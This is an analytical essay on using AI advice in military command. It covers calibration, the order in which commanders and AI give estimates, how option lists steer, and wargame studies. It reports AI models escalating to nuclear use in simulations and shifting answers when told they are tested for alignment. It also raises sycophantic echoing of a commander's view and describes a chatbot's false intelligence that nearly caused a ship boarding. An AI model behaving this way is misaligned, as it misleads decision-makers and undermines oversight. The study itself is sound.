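A percentage from an AI system belongs in a brief if the system has a track record on the same kind of question. A record on forecasts for the next 48 hours, for example, does not cover forecasts for the next 30 days. The record should also come from tests with the same model version, instructions and types of report that the headquarters uses. An update can change a model's behaviour considerably, as the fall from 92% to 51% between two OpenAI models shows, though that change was an improvement.

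The events used to test the system's confidence must be new to it. A language model's training data may include how a past crisis ended, so the model may appear to forecast an outcome it is only repeating. The safest method is to record and lock the forecasts before the outcome is known. Some test cases should include deception, such as decoy tanks, because an adversary will try to make the system confident in a wrong answer.

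Twenty cases are too few to test whether a system's stated confidence is accurate. If a perfectly calibrated system gives a 70% chance to each of twenty separate events, anywhere from 10 to 18 of them (50% to 90%) could easily happen. With a hundred events, the range narrows to roughly 61% to 79%, which is enough to detect a system whose "70%" events happen only half the time. Daily forecasts of the same mobilisation do not count as separate cases, because one mistaken assumption could make them all wrong. The results should show how often events happened at each level of stated probability, and how the system's Brier score compares with those of the unit's own analysts and of a forecaster who knows only the base rate.

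No headquarters will have a hundred comparable mobilisations to learn from, so its system will probably never have a record that justifies giving a percentage for the chance of war. It could build such a record on smaller questions that come up often, such as whether a brigade will receive fuel within two days or whether an exercise will end on schedule. Analysts could use those answers as evidence to estimate the probability of an attack themselves, and present their estimate with their reasons and their unit's past forecasting scores, if it has any.

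## Should the commander form a view before seeing the AI's?

If the commander and analysts are to estimate the chance of an attack themselves, the staff has to decide when to show them the system's figure. With AI first, the commander sees the 70% before or alongside the file. With human first, the commander reads the file and records an estimate, then sees the 70% and may revise. With AI on request, the 70% stays hidden until the commander asks for it. Human first and AI on request are forms of cognitive forcing, which adds a step to make people think before they accept advice.

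### Counting the AI's estimate twice

Suppose the commander would put the chance of attack at 40% from the file alone. The staff has no reason to trust either the commander's judgment or the system's more, so it plans to average the commander's 40% with the system's 70%, which gives 55%.

But the commander sees the 70% first, then reads the file and settles on 52%. The staff treats the 52% as an independent view and averages it with the 70% to get 61%. That average is 21 points above 40%, out of the 30 points between 40% and 70%, so the AI's estimate has a weight of 0.7 instead of the 0.5 the staff intended. The AI's estimate affects the result twice, first through the commander's judgment and again through the average.

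If the commander drifts a fraction d of the way towards the AI's estimate, and the staff then gives that estimate a weight of w, its total weight is

d + w(1 − d)

which here is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. Asking more officers does not help if they have all seen the 70%, because averaging ten estimates that have drifted leaves the drift in place.

Nobody chose the weight of 0.7, though it could be better than 0.5 if the system is more accurate than the commander. Nobody can correct it later either, because the commander no longer knows what they would have estimated from the file alone. The two estimates also seem to support each other more than they do, because the gap between them has shrunk from 30 points to 18 without any new evidence. If the commander had recorded the 40% first, the staff could have combined the figures with whatever weights it thought right.

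### Does order change how much people are swayed?

In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed 278 people four Amazon products, including a camera and a dog leash. Participants read a product description, then either an AI summary of customer reviews followed by four actual reviews, or the reviews followed by the summary. They rated the product on a five-point scale after each step.

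The published estimates imply that the summary moved people's attitudes about 0.9 points towards its verdict when it came before the reviews, and about 0.4 points when it came after them. The reviews had about the same influence in either position. Some of this pattern is sensible, because people who have just read the reviews learn little from a summary, while people who have read the summary still learn details from the reviews. The experiment's questions had no right answers, so it can't show which order led to better opinions.

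Negative summaries had more influence than positive ones. When the summary came first, a negative one moved attitudes by about 1.5 points and a positive one by about 0.3. This may be partly because the product descriptions had already made people fairly positive, leaving less room to move up. Still, a commander who reads an alarming summary first will probably find it hard to set aside.

People were also poor at noticing the summary's influence. They ranked it as more helpful than the reviews for 16% of products, but it influenced them more than the reviews did for about 28%. A commander's claim that the AI's estimate didn't influence them is therefore weak evidence.

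*Bias by Necessity* (Wu, Guo and Yiu, 2026) tested whether a wrong number influences people's estimates more when they see it first. In one experiment, 289 people estimated quantities with known values, such as the length of the Nile. They saw a number that was clearly too high or too low, either before or after some background information. On average, their estimates ended up about 51% of the way from that number to the truth when the number came first, and 68% when it came later. The numbers were worthless, so any movement towards them was an error. In a second experiment with 175 people, having to remember a six-digit number strengthened the effect of order. A commander keeping track of several developments at once may be similarly vulnerable.

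### Does thinking first make people more accurate?

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, asked 199 online workers to look at pictures of meals, find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and choose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient three times out of four. Some people saw its suggestion immediately. Others had to answer first, click a button to see it, or wait 30 seconds for it.

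When the AI was wrong about the ingredient, people who saw its suggestion from the start followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% for those in the cognitive forcing groups. Cognitive forcing also raised the share who found the right ingredient in these cases from 8% to 27%. But people with no AI found it 49% of the time, so cognitive forcing prevented less than half of the loss in accuracy.

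Over all questions, the two groups with AI did about equally well, at 56% and 57%. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, these averages imply that forcing reduced accuracy on the rest from about 72% to 67%. People followed less of the AI's advice, both good and bad. On these figures, cognitive forcing improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about one time in five.

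The experiment gives no reason to prefer one kind of forcing, because the differences between answering first, asking for the AI's advice and waiting for it could all be due to chance. But if the AI gives advice only on request, a commander who is already sure may never ask, and so miss a warning. The option of asking can also discourage people from saying "I don't know", as it did in the experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues.

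Specialists may behave differently from online workers. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists look for 33 kinds of abnormality in X-rays of 40 dogs. Eleven saw the AI's findings with each X-ray, and eight saw them only after recording their own. When the AI flagged an abnormality, the first group reported it 71% of the time and the second 65%. The gap was smaller for critical abnormalities, which need immediate care (67% and 65%). The radiologists may have been more careful with these, which would be encouraging for decisions as serious as a commander's.

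*From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial with clinicians, also compared the two orders. The table gives average accuracy or test scores from all three experiments.

| Experiment | No AI | AI first | AI later or on request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buçinca and colleagues, finding the ingredient | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Fogliato and colleagues, reading X-rays | not tested | 91% | 90% |
| *From Tool to Teammate*, diagnosing patients | 75% | 85% | 82% |

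Any of the differences between the last two columns could be due to chance. The X-ray figures are also an insensitive measure, because 93% of the possible abnormalities were absent, so a radiologist who reported no abnormalities would have scored 93%.

In these experiments the AI was usually right, so an order that made people rely on it less led them to reject good advice as well as bad. The case for having the commander form a view first is stronger on the border, where nobody knows how often the system's forecasts are right. If the AI in the meal experiment had been wrong half the time and people had behaved the same way, cognitive forcing would have raised accuracy by about seven points.

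### Is extra time enough?

A headquarters could instead show the AI's estimate first and give the commander longer to think about it. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 47 people who predicted whether students would pass a course. On some questions, the researchers reversed a correct AI prediction. People rejected these wrong predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds, and 67% when they had 25.

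A second experiment, with 479 people, was less encouraging. On questions where the AI was wrong and its confidence was low, people given 25 seconds and no AI were right 62% of the time. People given the same time and the AI's prediction were right 37.5% of the time. Another group, who were also told that the AI's confidence was low, were right 44% of the time. Over all questions, every group, including the one without AI, scored between 61% and 62%.

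Extra time therefore removed only part of the AI's influence. Misplaced trust probably explains some of the rest, because the researchers had said the AI was 85% accurate when it was right on only 60% of the questions. Even so, a commander who sees the 70% before spending an hour with the file can still be influenced by it, unlike one who has only the file.

### The first view can become an anchor

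A commander who records an estimate of 40% may then defend it. In the X-ray experiment, the radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's answer changed theirs in only 5% of the cases where the AI disagreed. The published accuracy figures imply that the AI was right in about two thirds of the remaining disagreements, so the radiologists passed up many useful corrections.

They also seemed to take the AI less seriously. They called it useful for 17% of the images, compared with 36% in the AI-first group. When they found a critical abnormality that the AI had not flagged, they wanted a colleague's opinion 9% of the time, compared with 22% in the AI-first group. These figures come from very few people, but recording a view first may turn over-trust into unwarranted distrust.

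The more confident people are in their first answer, the less likely they are to switch to an AI's different answer. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found this in 206 cases in which 27 people had first disagreed with the AI. The pattern held even after the researchers controlled for whether the person or the AI was right.

People who form a view before seeing the AI's can still change it. In *From Tool to Teammate*, clinicians who consulted the AI after making their own assessment improved their final diagnosis or next steps in 36% of cases. They worked through the cases with a language model, while the radiologists saw only a list of findings with confidence scores. Being able to discuss a case with the AI may make people more willing to reconsider.

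One proposed remedy is to have staff record their estimates in private. This stops junior officers from copying the commander and spares everyone the embarrassment of changing their mind in public, but it doesn't make people open to correction. The radiologists recorded their answers under anonymous identifiers, with no audience, and still hardly ever changed them.

Another option is to have someone else settle the disagreement. Berger and colleagues tested this by recombining judgments from their ten datasets. In their procedure, a person and an AI answer separately, and if they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's advice breaks the tie. The procedure was right about 4.5 percentage points more often than giving one person the AI's advice. When the AI had correctly disagreed with the first person, the second person sided with the AI 71% of the time, about twice the rate at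 which people switched to the AI's answer after giving their own.

The procedure gave less protection against wrong AI answers. Tie-breakers rejected the AI's wrong answers 47% of the time, compared with 80% for people defending their own first answer. The procedure scored about 10 points better than ordinary advice when the AI was right and 12 points worse when it was wrong. It therefore beats ordinary advice only if the AI is right more than about 53% of the time. The AIs in these datasets were right 77% of the time, but a system that forecasts wars may not reach 53%.

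A tie-breaker also takes time, since the first person and the AI disagreed in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. In the border example, a second intelligence officer could read the file without seeing either estimate and record a third. The commander would still decide, but could see whether the officer's estimate was closer to the commander's 40% or the AI's 70%. An estimate of 65% would give the commander a reason to reconsider that didn't come from the AI.

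### The AI may echo the commander

Having the commander form a view first creates another risk if the model has access to that view. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its user's stated view. Suppose the system would give 70% on its own, but gives 55% when told that the commander favours 40%. The staff averages 40% and 55% to get 47.5%, which gives the system's independent estimate a weight of only 0.25 instead of the intended 0.5. This is the double-counting problem in reverse, because the commander's view now counts twice. The apparent near-agreement may also make the commander more confident in that view.

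Wu and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that this could happen. They gave twelve language models estimation questions preceded by irrelevant numbers, and the models' answers shifted toward those numbers. The rate of anchoring was 42% for GPT-4 and 51% for Llama-3-70B, and the effect was stronger when the number came earlier in the text. These models are several generations old. Wu and colleagues also argue mathematically that a model that processes text from left to right can't be entirely free of such effects, but their argument doesn't establish how large the effects are in a current model.

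Their experiment tested anchoring on a number, not deference to a person. A model's estimate could be unaffected by an irrelevant number and still shift towards a general's opinion, or the reverse. A headquarters can test its own system by giving it the same file with a note that the commander favours 20%, 40% or 80%, and once with no note. To separate deference from anchoring, the headquarters can repeat the test with the same figures attributed to an unnamed private. If the system's estimate moves more for the commander than for the private, rank is affecting the estimate. Each version needs several runs, because a language model can give different answers to the same question.

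The simplest safeguard is to withhold the commander's estimate from the model, but other inputs can still reveal it. A request to "confirm that this is an exercise" does so, and the chat history or the commander's planning guidance may too. The staff could therefore ask a standard, neutral question in a fresh session, with only the evidence file attached, and save the answer before anyone discusses it with the model. Planning tools need the commander's guidance because a plan has to serve the commander's purpose, which is a reason to estimate the enemy's intentions separately from the planning.

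### When there is no time

The commander may not have an hour for the file. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026) tested how the best time to consult an AI depends on the deadline. The study gave 393 people partly conflicting documents about chemical contamination in a town and asked them to write a reasoned decision. Participants had either 10 or 30 minutes. They could use a chatbot with access to the documents during the first third of that time, the last third, all of it or none of it. The scores below mainly reflect how many valid arguments people made.

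| When people could use the AI | Score with 10 minutes | Score with 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 |

With 10 minutes, people who had the AI from the start clearly did better than those who got it late, but with 30 minutes, people who started alone tended to do better. This reversal was statistically clear overall, although the differences between individual groups at 30 minutes could be due to chance.

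Among people with 30 minutes, those who got the AI late also made less one-sided arguments than people without AI, and made about as many. People who had the AI throughout remembered less of the documents than those who never had it. Remembering less would put a commander at a disadvantage when the situation changed and the old summary no longer applied.

This experiment is the closest of these to staff work, because people had to weigh documents of uneven reliability. But it measured argument quality, not whether the decision was right. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o, which is far behind current models, so the point at which starting alone becomes worthwhile may now be later than 30 minutes.

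The objection about time therefore holds for very short deadlines, but seeing the AI's advice first is also riskier under time pressure. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 316 people solved logic puzzles about which medicine to give to sick aliens. Those under time pressure answered faster when the AI's recommendation came first, but they also followed more of its wrong recommendations. In an earlier experiment with 159 people, those who had worked under time pressure behaved much the same after the researchers removed it. Officers who always train under time pressure may likewise keep their habits when they have a whole day to decide.

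Recording a view need not take long. The radiologists spent about 190 seconds on each image in either order. Most of the time goes into reading the evidence, and a mobilisation usually builds up over days, so the commander can read the file and record an estimate each morning before the system's daily summary arrives. If the system then reports 70% at three in the morning, the commander already has a recent view to compare it with.

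Planning ahead can save more time. While the border is quiet, the commander and staff can agree which signs would justify moving a brigade, such as field hospitals and blood supplies going forward with the armour. During the crisis, they then check whether those signs are present. This is quicker than forming a judgment from scratch, and it reduces the influence of the 70% on their judgment.

None of these experiments tested plans made in advance, and such plans could cause anchoring too. A neighbouring country preparing for a short raid may never move its field hospitals, and a commander who waits for that sign would miss the attack. The staff should therefore date each recorded estimate and each list of signs, and revise both when important new evidence arrives, if possible before looking at the system's latest figure.

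## Should the AI give one recommendation, several options or none?

Once the commander has judged how likely an attack is, the staff has to propose a response. A decision-support system could recommend one course of action, offer several, or only assess options that the commander names. The format affects how much of the decision the system makes, and a list of options can steer the commander even when the system recommends none of them.

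### Four formats for the same advice

Suppose the system's analysis favours moving two brigades to the border.

| Format | What the commander sees | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Single recommendation | "Move two brigades to the border." | Other plans come up only if someone proposes them |
| Ranked list | 1. Move two brigades. 2. Put one brigade on alert in barracks. 3. Send a reconnaissance flight and a query through diplomats. | The top entry can work much like a single recommendation |
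| Unranked set | The same three plans, in random order and equal detail | The commander loses the system's judgment of which plan is best |
| Evidence on named options | The commander names "wait 48 hours". The system lists the notice of an exercise in favour, and the field hospitals moving forward against. | Nobody examines a plan that the commander didn't think of |

French and Lindsay (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in Military Decision-Making*, argue that AI should offer several courses of action, with the pros and cons of each, and never only one, because a lone option "becomes the voice of authority". They also expect a list to help people under stress, who may fixate on the immediate threat or believe they have only two choices. For example, a commander who thinks the choice is to reinforce the border or be overrun might not consider putting a brigade on alert without moving it.

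Their evidence supports the warning about single recommendations better than it supports the remedy. They describe a small 1992 experiment in a NASA flight simulator. An automatic checklist suggested shutting down engine 1, although the instruments showed worse damage to engine 2. Three quarters of the crews with that checklist shut down engine 1, compared with a quarter of those with a paper checklist. The crews with the automatic checklist also discussed much less information before acting. But no crew received a list of options, so the experiment can't show that a list would have protected them.

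In 2023, the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed a different arrangement, which he called evaluative AI. The person puts forward the hypotheses or options, and the machine supplies evidence for and against each without recommending any. Miller was concerned that people who receive a recommendation may accept or dismiss it without weighing the evidence. On the border, the commander would decide which plans to consider, and the system would search the file for facts against each, including the commander's favourite.

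However, a commander who names an option can reveal a preference, and a language model may then favour that option. The commander could reduce this risk by having a staff officer enter at least three options, including one the commander dislikes, without saying who prefers which. Asking the commander to name the options also does not help if the commander has overlooked the best plan, which is the problem option generators are meant to solve. A headquarters could combine the two methods by having the commander name options first and the system then add any that are missing.

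### How a list can steer

The simplest way a list of plans can influence a commander is through its order. When a tool produces hundreds of plans, as some did in the Air Force trials, the commander is unlikely to consider one near the bottom. Even with three plans, the commander may read the first most carefully and compare the others with it. Shuffling the order for each reader stops the same plan from benefiting every time, though it doesn't remove the effect.

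The order of options can also influence a model's choice. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight language models multiple-choice questions on nuclear policy and shuffled the answers. On questions about whether to cooperate with an arms-control agreement, Llama 4 Maverick chose the second of the two answers 65% of the time. This was the largest imbalance, and most others were much smaller. A staff that asks a model to rank its plans should still repeat the request with the plans in a different order.

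A default is the option that goes ahead with the least effort. Suppose the system has already drafted the orders for moving two brigades, while every other plan would need an hour of staff work. Even if the screen presents all the plans as equal, a tired staff has a strong reason to choose the finished one. In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026) warns of the same effect in targeting software. Approval becomes the default if approving a target takes one click and questioning it takes five.

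A weak option can act as a decoy that makes another look better. Moving two brigades looks moderate if the list also includes moving three, which would leave the capital undefended. Without that option, moving two would be the most forceful plan on the list, and the commander might see it that way. This can happen without anyone intending it, because software told to produce three options will produce three even if only two are worth considering.

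The options may also share an assumption. Plans to move one, two or three brigades are all based on the assumption that the neighbour is about to attack, so a commander who chooses among them accepts it without anyone discussing it. A staff can check for this by writing beside each plan what would have to be true for it to be the best choice. If every plan depends on a coming attack, the system should add one that would be best if the mobilisation is an exercise, and another that would be best if the neighbour is mobilising out of fear of the commander's own manoeuvres.

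### Options the commander never sees

Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, argues that AI can narrow a decision before it reaches the commander. A system that searches imagery and shows only the best target has discarded the other targets and any competing interpretation of what it found. Talbert calls this the triage trap and distinguishes it from automation bias in the narrow sense, which is giving the machine's suggestion too much weight when the alternatives are visible.

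The two problems need different remedies. Training officers to be sceptical can help when they see three plans and have to decide how much to trust the ranking. It helps much less when the best plan is absent, because nothing on the screen suggests that it is missing. A sceptical commander might reject all three plans, but could also pick the least bad one and feel satisfied at having overruled the machine. Talbert therefore wants military doctrine to specify when a system must show competing hypotheses, alternative targets or its own uncertainty, even if this takes longer.

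Talbert supports the argument mainly with reasoning and examples. In one training exercise, an AI system monitoring a hotel's cameras failed to recognise a role-player who slipped out of a side exit in a simple disguise. It gave that camera low priority and ranked more confident matches elsewhere above it. After another sensor suggested that the role-player had left, an analyst rewound the footage by hand and recognised the person's uneven walk. The analyst could correct the error only because the system had kept the footage it ranked low.

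A planning tool could keep the plans it rejects, with a one-line reason for each. Suppose it scores plans by how many troops they put on the border within two days. A diplomatic query would score zero and be rejected, although it might be the best first step. A staff officer who reads "rejected: adds no troops" will see that the scoring rule is at fault.

To test whether their lists of answers left anything out, Jensen and colleagues repeated some questions with "None of the above" added and asked the models what they would recommend instead. The models chose "None of the above" in 12 of 64 answers about escalation, meaning a move to more forceful action, and in 14 of 24 about arms control. All 14 arms control answers proposed cooperating on certain conditions, while the original list offered only cooperating or refusing. Across all topics, most of the alternatives were still close to a listed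 answer, so the lists often missed only a detail. But conditions can matter a great deal in a crisis, because "Pull back one brigade if the neighbour does the same" is a different plan from either staying or withdrawing.

Repeating a request can also recover missing options, because a language model's output varies from one run to the next. If a plan appears in one run out of five on average, a single request will miss it 80% of the time, five independent requests will all miss it about 33% of the time, and ten will all miss it about 11% of the time. Repetition won't recover a plan that the model never produces.

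Some filtering is unavoidable, since human staffs also discard most ideas before briefing the commander. But the commander can ask an officer what the staff rejected and why, whereas software may keep no record. Bad filtering by a human staff affects one headquarters, while a tool's scoring rule could remove the same kind of plan at every headquarters that uses the tool.

### Two exercises at the US Army War College

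Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe a wargame about the Pacific on 18 July 2025 in which one team of officers planned with Donovan, a generative AI system from Scale AI that ran on GPT-4o. The organisers had discouraged the team from using it at the outset because of lessons from earlier experiments, but the team asked it for solutions as soon as the rules allowed.

Donovan's first plan looked sound but ignored resource limits. The players took thirty minutes to realise this, and even then one defended the plan by saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf report that the plan anchored the team's thinking, delayed necessary changes and nearly cost the team the game. A second plan built on different resources might have exposed the problem sooner, since the players would have had to ask what each plan needed, but Donovan could also have produced several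 plans with the same flaw.

An exercise earlier that month shows that both people and software can miss an option. Army strategists in training had to propose US policy after a Chinese cyber-attack. Neither the scenario, the students' papers nor the AI's output mentioned Taiwan. The lead facilitator noticed because earlier classes had discussed Taiwan, when it was more often in the news. The AI's first recommendation was far more aggressive than the policy the students eventually proposed, so they didn't simply adopt it.

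Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that generative AI can't reason about situations without precedent. The exercise only weakly supports such a broad claim, because the students also missed Taiwan and the model was GPT-4o, which newer models have far surpassed. Wilcox and Metcalf call their own evidence anecdotal, and neither exercise had a matched team that received the advice in another format. The Taiwan case does suggest asking someone who has read neither the AI's output nor the staff's papers what is missing.

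### Why the options may lean towards force

A planning tool may favour military action simply because of the data it has. If its database covers brigades, fuel and road distances but not diplomatic contacts, it can produce a detailed plan for moving troops but only a vague one for talks. The commander may then assume that the more detailed plan is better.

Language models may also tend to favor certain options. Researchers have tested this by placing models in simulated crises and recording their choices. The models in these studies act alone, with no human receiving the advice and making the decision, so the results can indicate which options a system might list but not what a commander would do with them.

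In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Claude Sonnet 4 used tactical nuclear weapons, or went further, in 86% of its games, Gemini 3 Flash in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but they never chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender. For the commander on the border, a list from such a model might contain stronger and weaker military responses but no offer to the neighbour.

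Models differ too much to generalise about how AI behaves. In Jensen and colleagues' escalation questions, the share of answers that threatened or used nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM. Nearly all of these were threats, and every model chose actual use in under 2% of answers. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) had nine models advise a nuclear power that was winning against a defenceless opponent. With English prompts, Claude Opus 4.6 never recommended a launch, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended one in 40% of runs, and four other models recommended one every time. The game made launching a certain win without retaliation and told the model that its leaders expected victory, so models may have recommended a launch partly because they were following the game's rules.

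A model can also give different answers to the same question. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and all five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions. On 24%, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A commander who sees only one run would not know that another might have recommended something very different.

Other studies found much more restraint. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) reports that models in crisis scenarios chose the most escalatory option only once in over 700 decisions. In a simulated Taiwan crisis described in *Artificial Instinct*, a report from the National Security Institute at George Mason University, the human players kept escalating while the AI played defensively. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) gave six models the same briefings and choices as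 students in four simulations. The models mostly justified their choices in terms of stability, cooperation and reducing risk, yet the severity of their actions rose significantly between the first and second rounds. The students' choices also tended to become more severe. A calm explanation therefore doesn't guarantee a mild plan, and staff should judge the proposed actions separately from the explanations.

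The game's design may explain some of the disagreement. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) ran a wargame in which AI players led two nuclear-armed states with a long-standing border dispute. When the players set their own goals, they avoided war, even after one side received extra nuclear weapons. When that side had the explicit goal of resolving the dispute on its own terms, the game led to nuclear strikes.

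League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Their players could also write their own moves, while Payne's chose from a menu, so League and Dawson can't tell which difference explains why their first two versions were calmer. They mention a rival explanation by Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who think models escalate because their training text covers coercion and deterrence much more than de-escalation.

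If the stated goal affects which options an AI lists, military planning tools are especially susceptible, because the commander's guidance always gives them a goal. "Secure the border on our terms" and "prevent an invasion without provoking one" could produce different lists of options from the same file. The staff can try both wordings and see which options appear under only one.

### How far instructions change the advice

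Simple instructions can change a model's choices considerably. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models how willing they would be to start a war in scenarios that varied the chance of success, public support, casualties and cost. Adding one sentence about being tested lowered every model's average willingness. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) had one small model, Mistral-7B, play eight countries over 14 simulated days and scored how far each country escalated.

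| Study | Change to the instructions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chupilkin | Adding "You are tested for alignment with human values" | Average willingness to start a war fell from 21 to 7 out of 100 |
| Elbaum and Panter | Asking for private thoughts on de-escalation before each move | Escalation score fell by 57% |
| Elbaum and Panter | Asking for thoughts on balancing aims and risks | Escalation score fell by 28% |
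| Elbaum and Panter | Adding about 50 words on how escalation works | Escalation score fell by 8% |
| Touchent | Telling Claude Sonnet 4.6 to do all its reasoning in English | Launch recommendations rose from 40% to 93% |
| Jensen and colleagues | Adding that the state's survival is at risk and a strategic nuclear strike is possible | Nuclear choices rose by 4 to 8 points in three of eight models, with no clear change in the others |

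Touchent's result shows that an instruction can have effects its writer didn't intend. The sentence about reasoning in English doesn't mention force. When "English" was changed to "Japanese" in that sentence, the model recommended a launch in 37% of runs, although the rest of the prompt was still in English.

A staff officer who types "we need a decision by 0600" could also be changing which plans the system proposes. In Payne's games, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of cases without a deadline and in every case with one. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the deadlines may not be the only cause.

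Advice to use less force isn't always better. In Chupilkin's study, Gemini 3.1 Pro's average fell from 27 to almost zero, which means it gave nearly the same answer whatever the chance of success or the number of casualties. A system that always advises restraint gives the commander no information about this particular mobilisation and might leave the border undefended. Across all 20 models, the added sentence mainly reduced the weight given to the chance of success and public support, and didn't clearly increase the weight given to civilian deaths. A commander who saw only the new ranking would not know that the added sentence had changed the reasons behind the answers.

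Elbaum and Panter argue that such simple fixes make calls to restrict these models premature. But they tested only one model, with ten runs per instruction, and didn't measure whether the countries achieved any aim besides avoiding escalation. Even with the de-escalation instruction, the score rose over the 14 days. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (Adl and Williams, 2026) found a similar pattern in a simulated dispute over Greenland. All eight models escalated more when the prompt raised the possibility of US coercion, and prompts that stressed international law and self-determination brought escalation back to near its original level.

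A headquarters can run comparable tests on its own system before a crisis. Staff could give it the same file several times, with and without a deadline, under two versions of the goal, and with the names of the two states swapped. For each version, they would count how many proposed plans use force and how many offer the neighbour anything. In Jensen and colleagues' study, nuclear choices averaged 31% when the model advised North Korea and 10% when it advised the United States. Some of that gap may reflect real differences in doctrine, so a change after swapping the names is a reason to examine the plans more closely but not proof of bias. Staff should also keep the full instructions with every list, since a later reader can't interpret the ranking without them.

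### When withholding a recommendation costs accuracy

If the AI's judgments are better than the commander's, hiding its recommendation makes decisions worse. In the meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, people did better overall when they saw the AI's suggestion than when they had no AI, even though they did worse on the questions the AI got wrong.

The same trade-off applies to lists of plans. Suppose the best plan is the system's first choice in 80% of cases and among its top three in 95%. A commander who always takes the first choice is right 80% of the time. With the same three plans unranked, the commander does as well only by picking out the best plan, when it is there, at least

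0.80 / 0.95 = 84%

of the time. A commander who manages 70% will be right in only about 67% of cases overall, so hiding the ranking costs 13 points. For a weaker system, whose first choice is best in 40% of cases and whose top three include the best plan in 75%, the commander needs to pick it out only 53% of the time. A commander who manages 70% then does better with the unranked set, at about 53% overall, than by following the system's first choice.

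A headquarters can estimate these figures for tasks it performs often and can score afterwards, such as routing fuel convoys. If a tool has a good record on such tasks, it should recommend the best route, because asking an officer to choose from an unranked set would waste time and fuel. No such record exists for responses to a mobilisation, and even the outcome may not show which plan was best.

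French and Lindsay's rule that a system must never offer only one option also fails when time is very short. Talbert accepts that missile defence has to give up some safeguards because a delay of seconds can be fatal. The rule fails too when only one plan is workable, for example because the other roads are flooded. Adding two impossible plans would make the list look balanced without giving the commander any more choice. The system should instead present the one plan, state that it found no workable alternative, and name the constraint that ruled out the rest, so that an engineer can check the roads.

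When there is more time, the system can delay its recommendation instead of withholding it. Talbert suggests hiding the system's confidence score until the analyst has recorded a judgment, and a headquarters could treat the ranking the same way. The commander would read the three plans unranked, note a preference, and then see which plan the system ranks first and why. This has a drawback too, because people who have committed to an answer often keep it even when the machine is right. To reduce that risk, the commander could note before seeing the ranking what would justify switching plans, such as a fuel shortage or a faster route for the enemy, and then check whether the system's reasons include it.

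## Do sources and explanations help commanders catch errors?

In spring 2026, during the US war with Iran, US forces received an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The military prepared to intercept the ship, but the claim was false and had come from an AI chatbot. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode for CNN in September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

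Commanders benefit from forming a view before seeing the AI's, or from reading its options unranked, only if they know that an AI produced the advice. The commanders in this case apparently did not know, so they needed a report that showed its origins.

### How a chatbot's conclusion became an intelligence report

*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) retells CNN's account, which came from four unnamed people. An analyst at a special operations command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and concluded that the cargo included the nuclear components. The analyst used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military.

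According to two of CNN's sources, armed personnel were preparing to board. Military aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely at the intelligence, discovered the chatbot's mistake and stopped the operation. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". The remark about war is one person's opinion, and a boarding might have led only to a diplomatic crisis. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions, and CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying.

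The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* (2026) describes the report as "formatted like any other". A familiar format gives readers several reasons to trust a report.

| What readers saw | What they could reasonably infer | What they needed to know |
|---|---|---|
| The usual layout | An analyst had weighed the evidence | A chatbot had drawn the conclusion, and AI had also helped with the layout |
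| A special operations command as the origin | A specialist had identified the cargo | Whether anyone had compared the conclusion with the manifest |
| A finding that drew on secret intercepts | The intercepts supported the claim | Whether any intercept mentioned nuclear components |

The middle column is an inference about what the commanders were thinking, which CNN's sources did not describe. Keating (2026) also points out in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that outsiders don't know exactly how the analyst used the chatbot or how officials found the error.

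Before language models, a well-made report was at least weak evidence of care, because someone had to know the format and spend hours on it. AI can produce the same layout in seconds, whether the finding is sound or false. Jacquelyn Schneider, a wargaming researcher at Stanford and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question their data. With AI, she said, they have "so much less visibility into where the data is coming from".

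Using AI twice may also have looked like two stages of work, although the second added no evidence. Suppose one ship in a thousand carries nuclear components, and a chatbot flags 95% of those ships but also 1% of the others. A flagged ship then has only about a 9% chance of carrying nuclear components, because ships without them are so much more common. Asking an AI to format that finding doesn't change the chance, whereas a second, independent check that is equally accurate and also comes back positive would raise it to about 90%.

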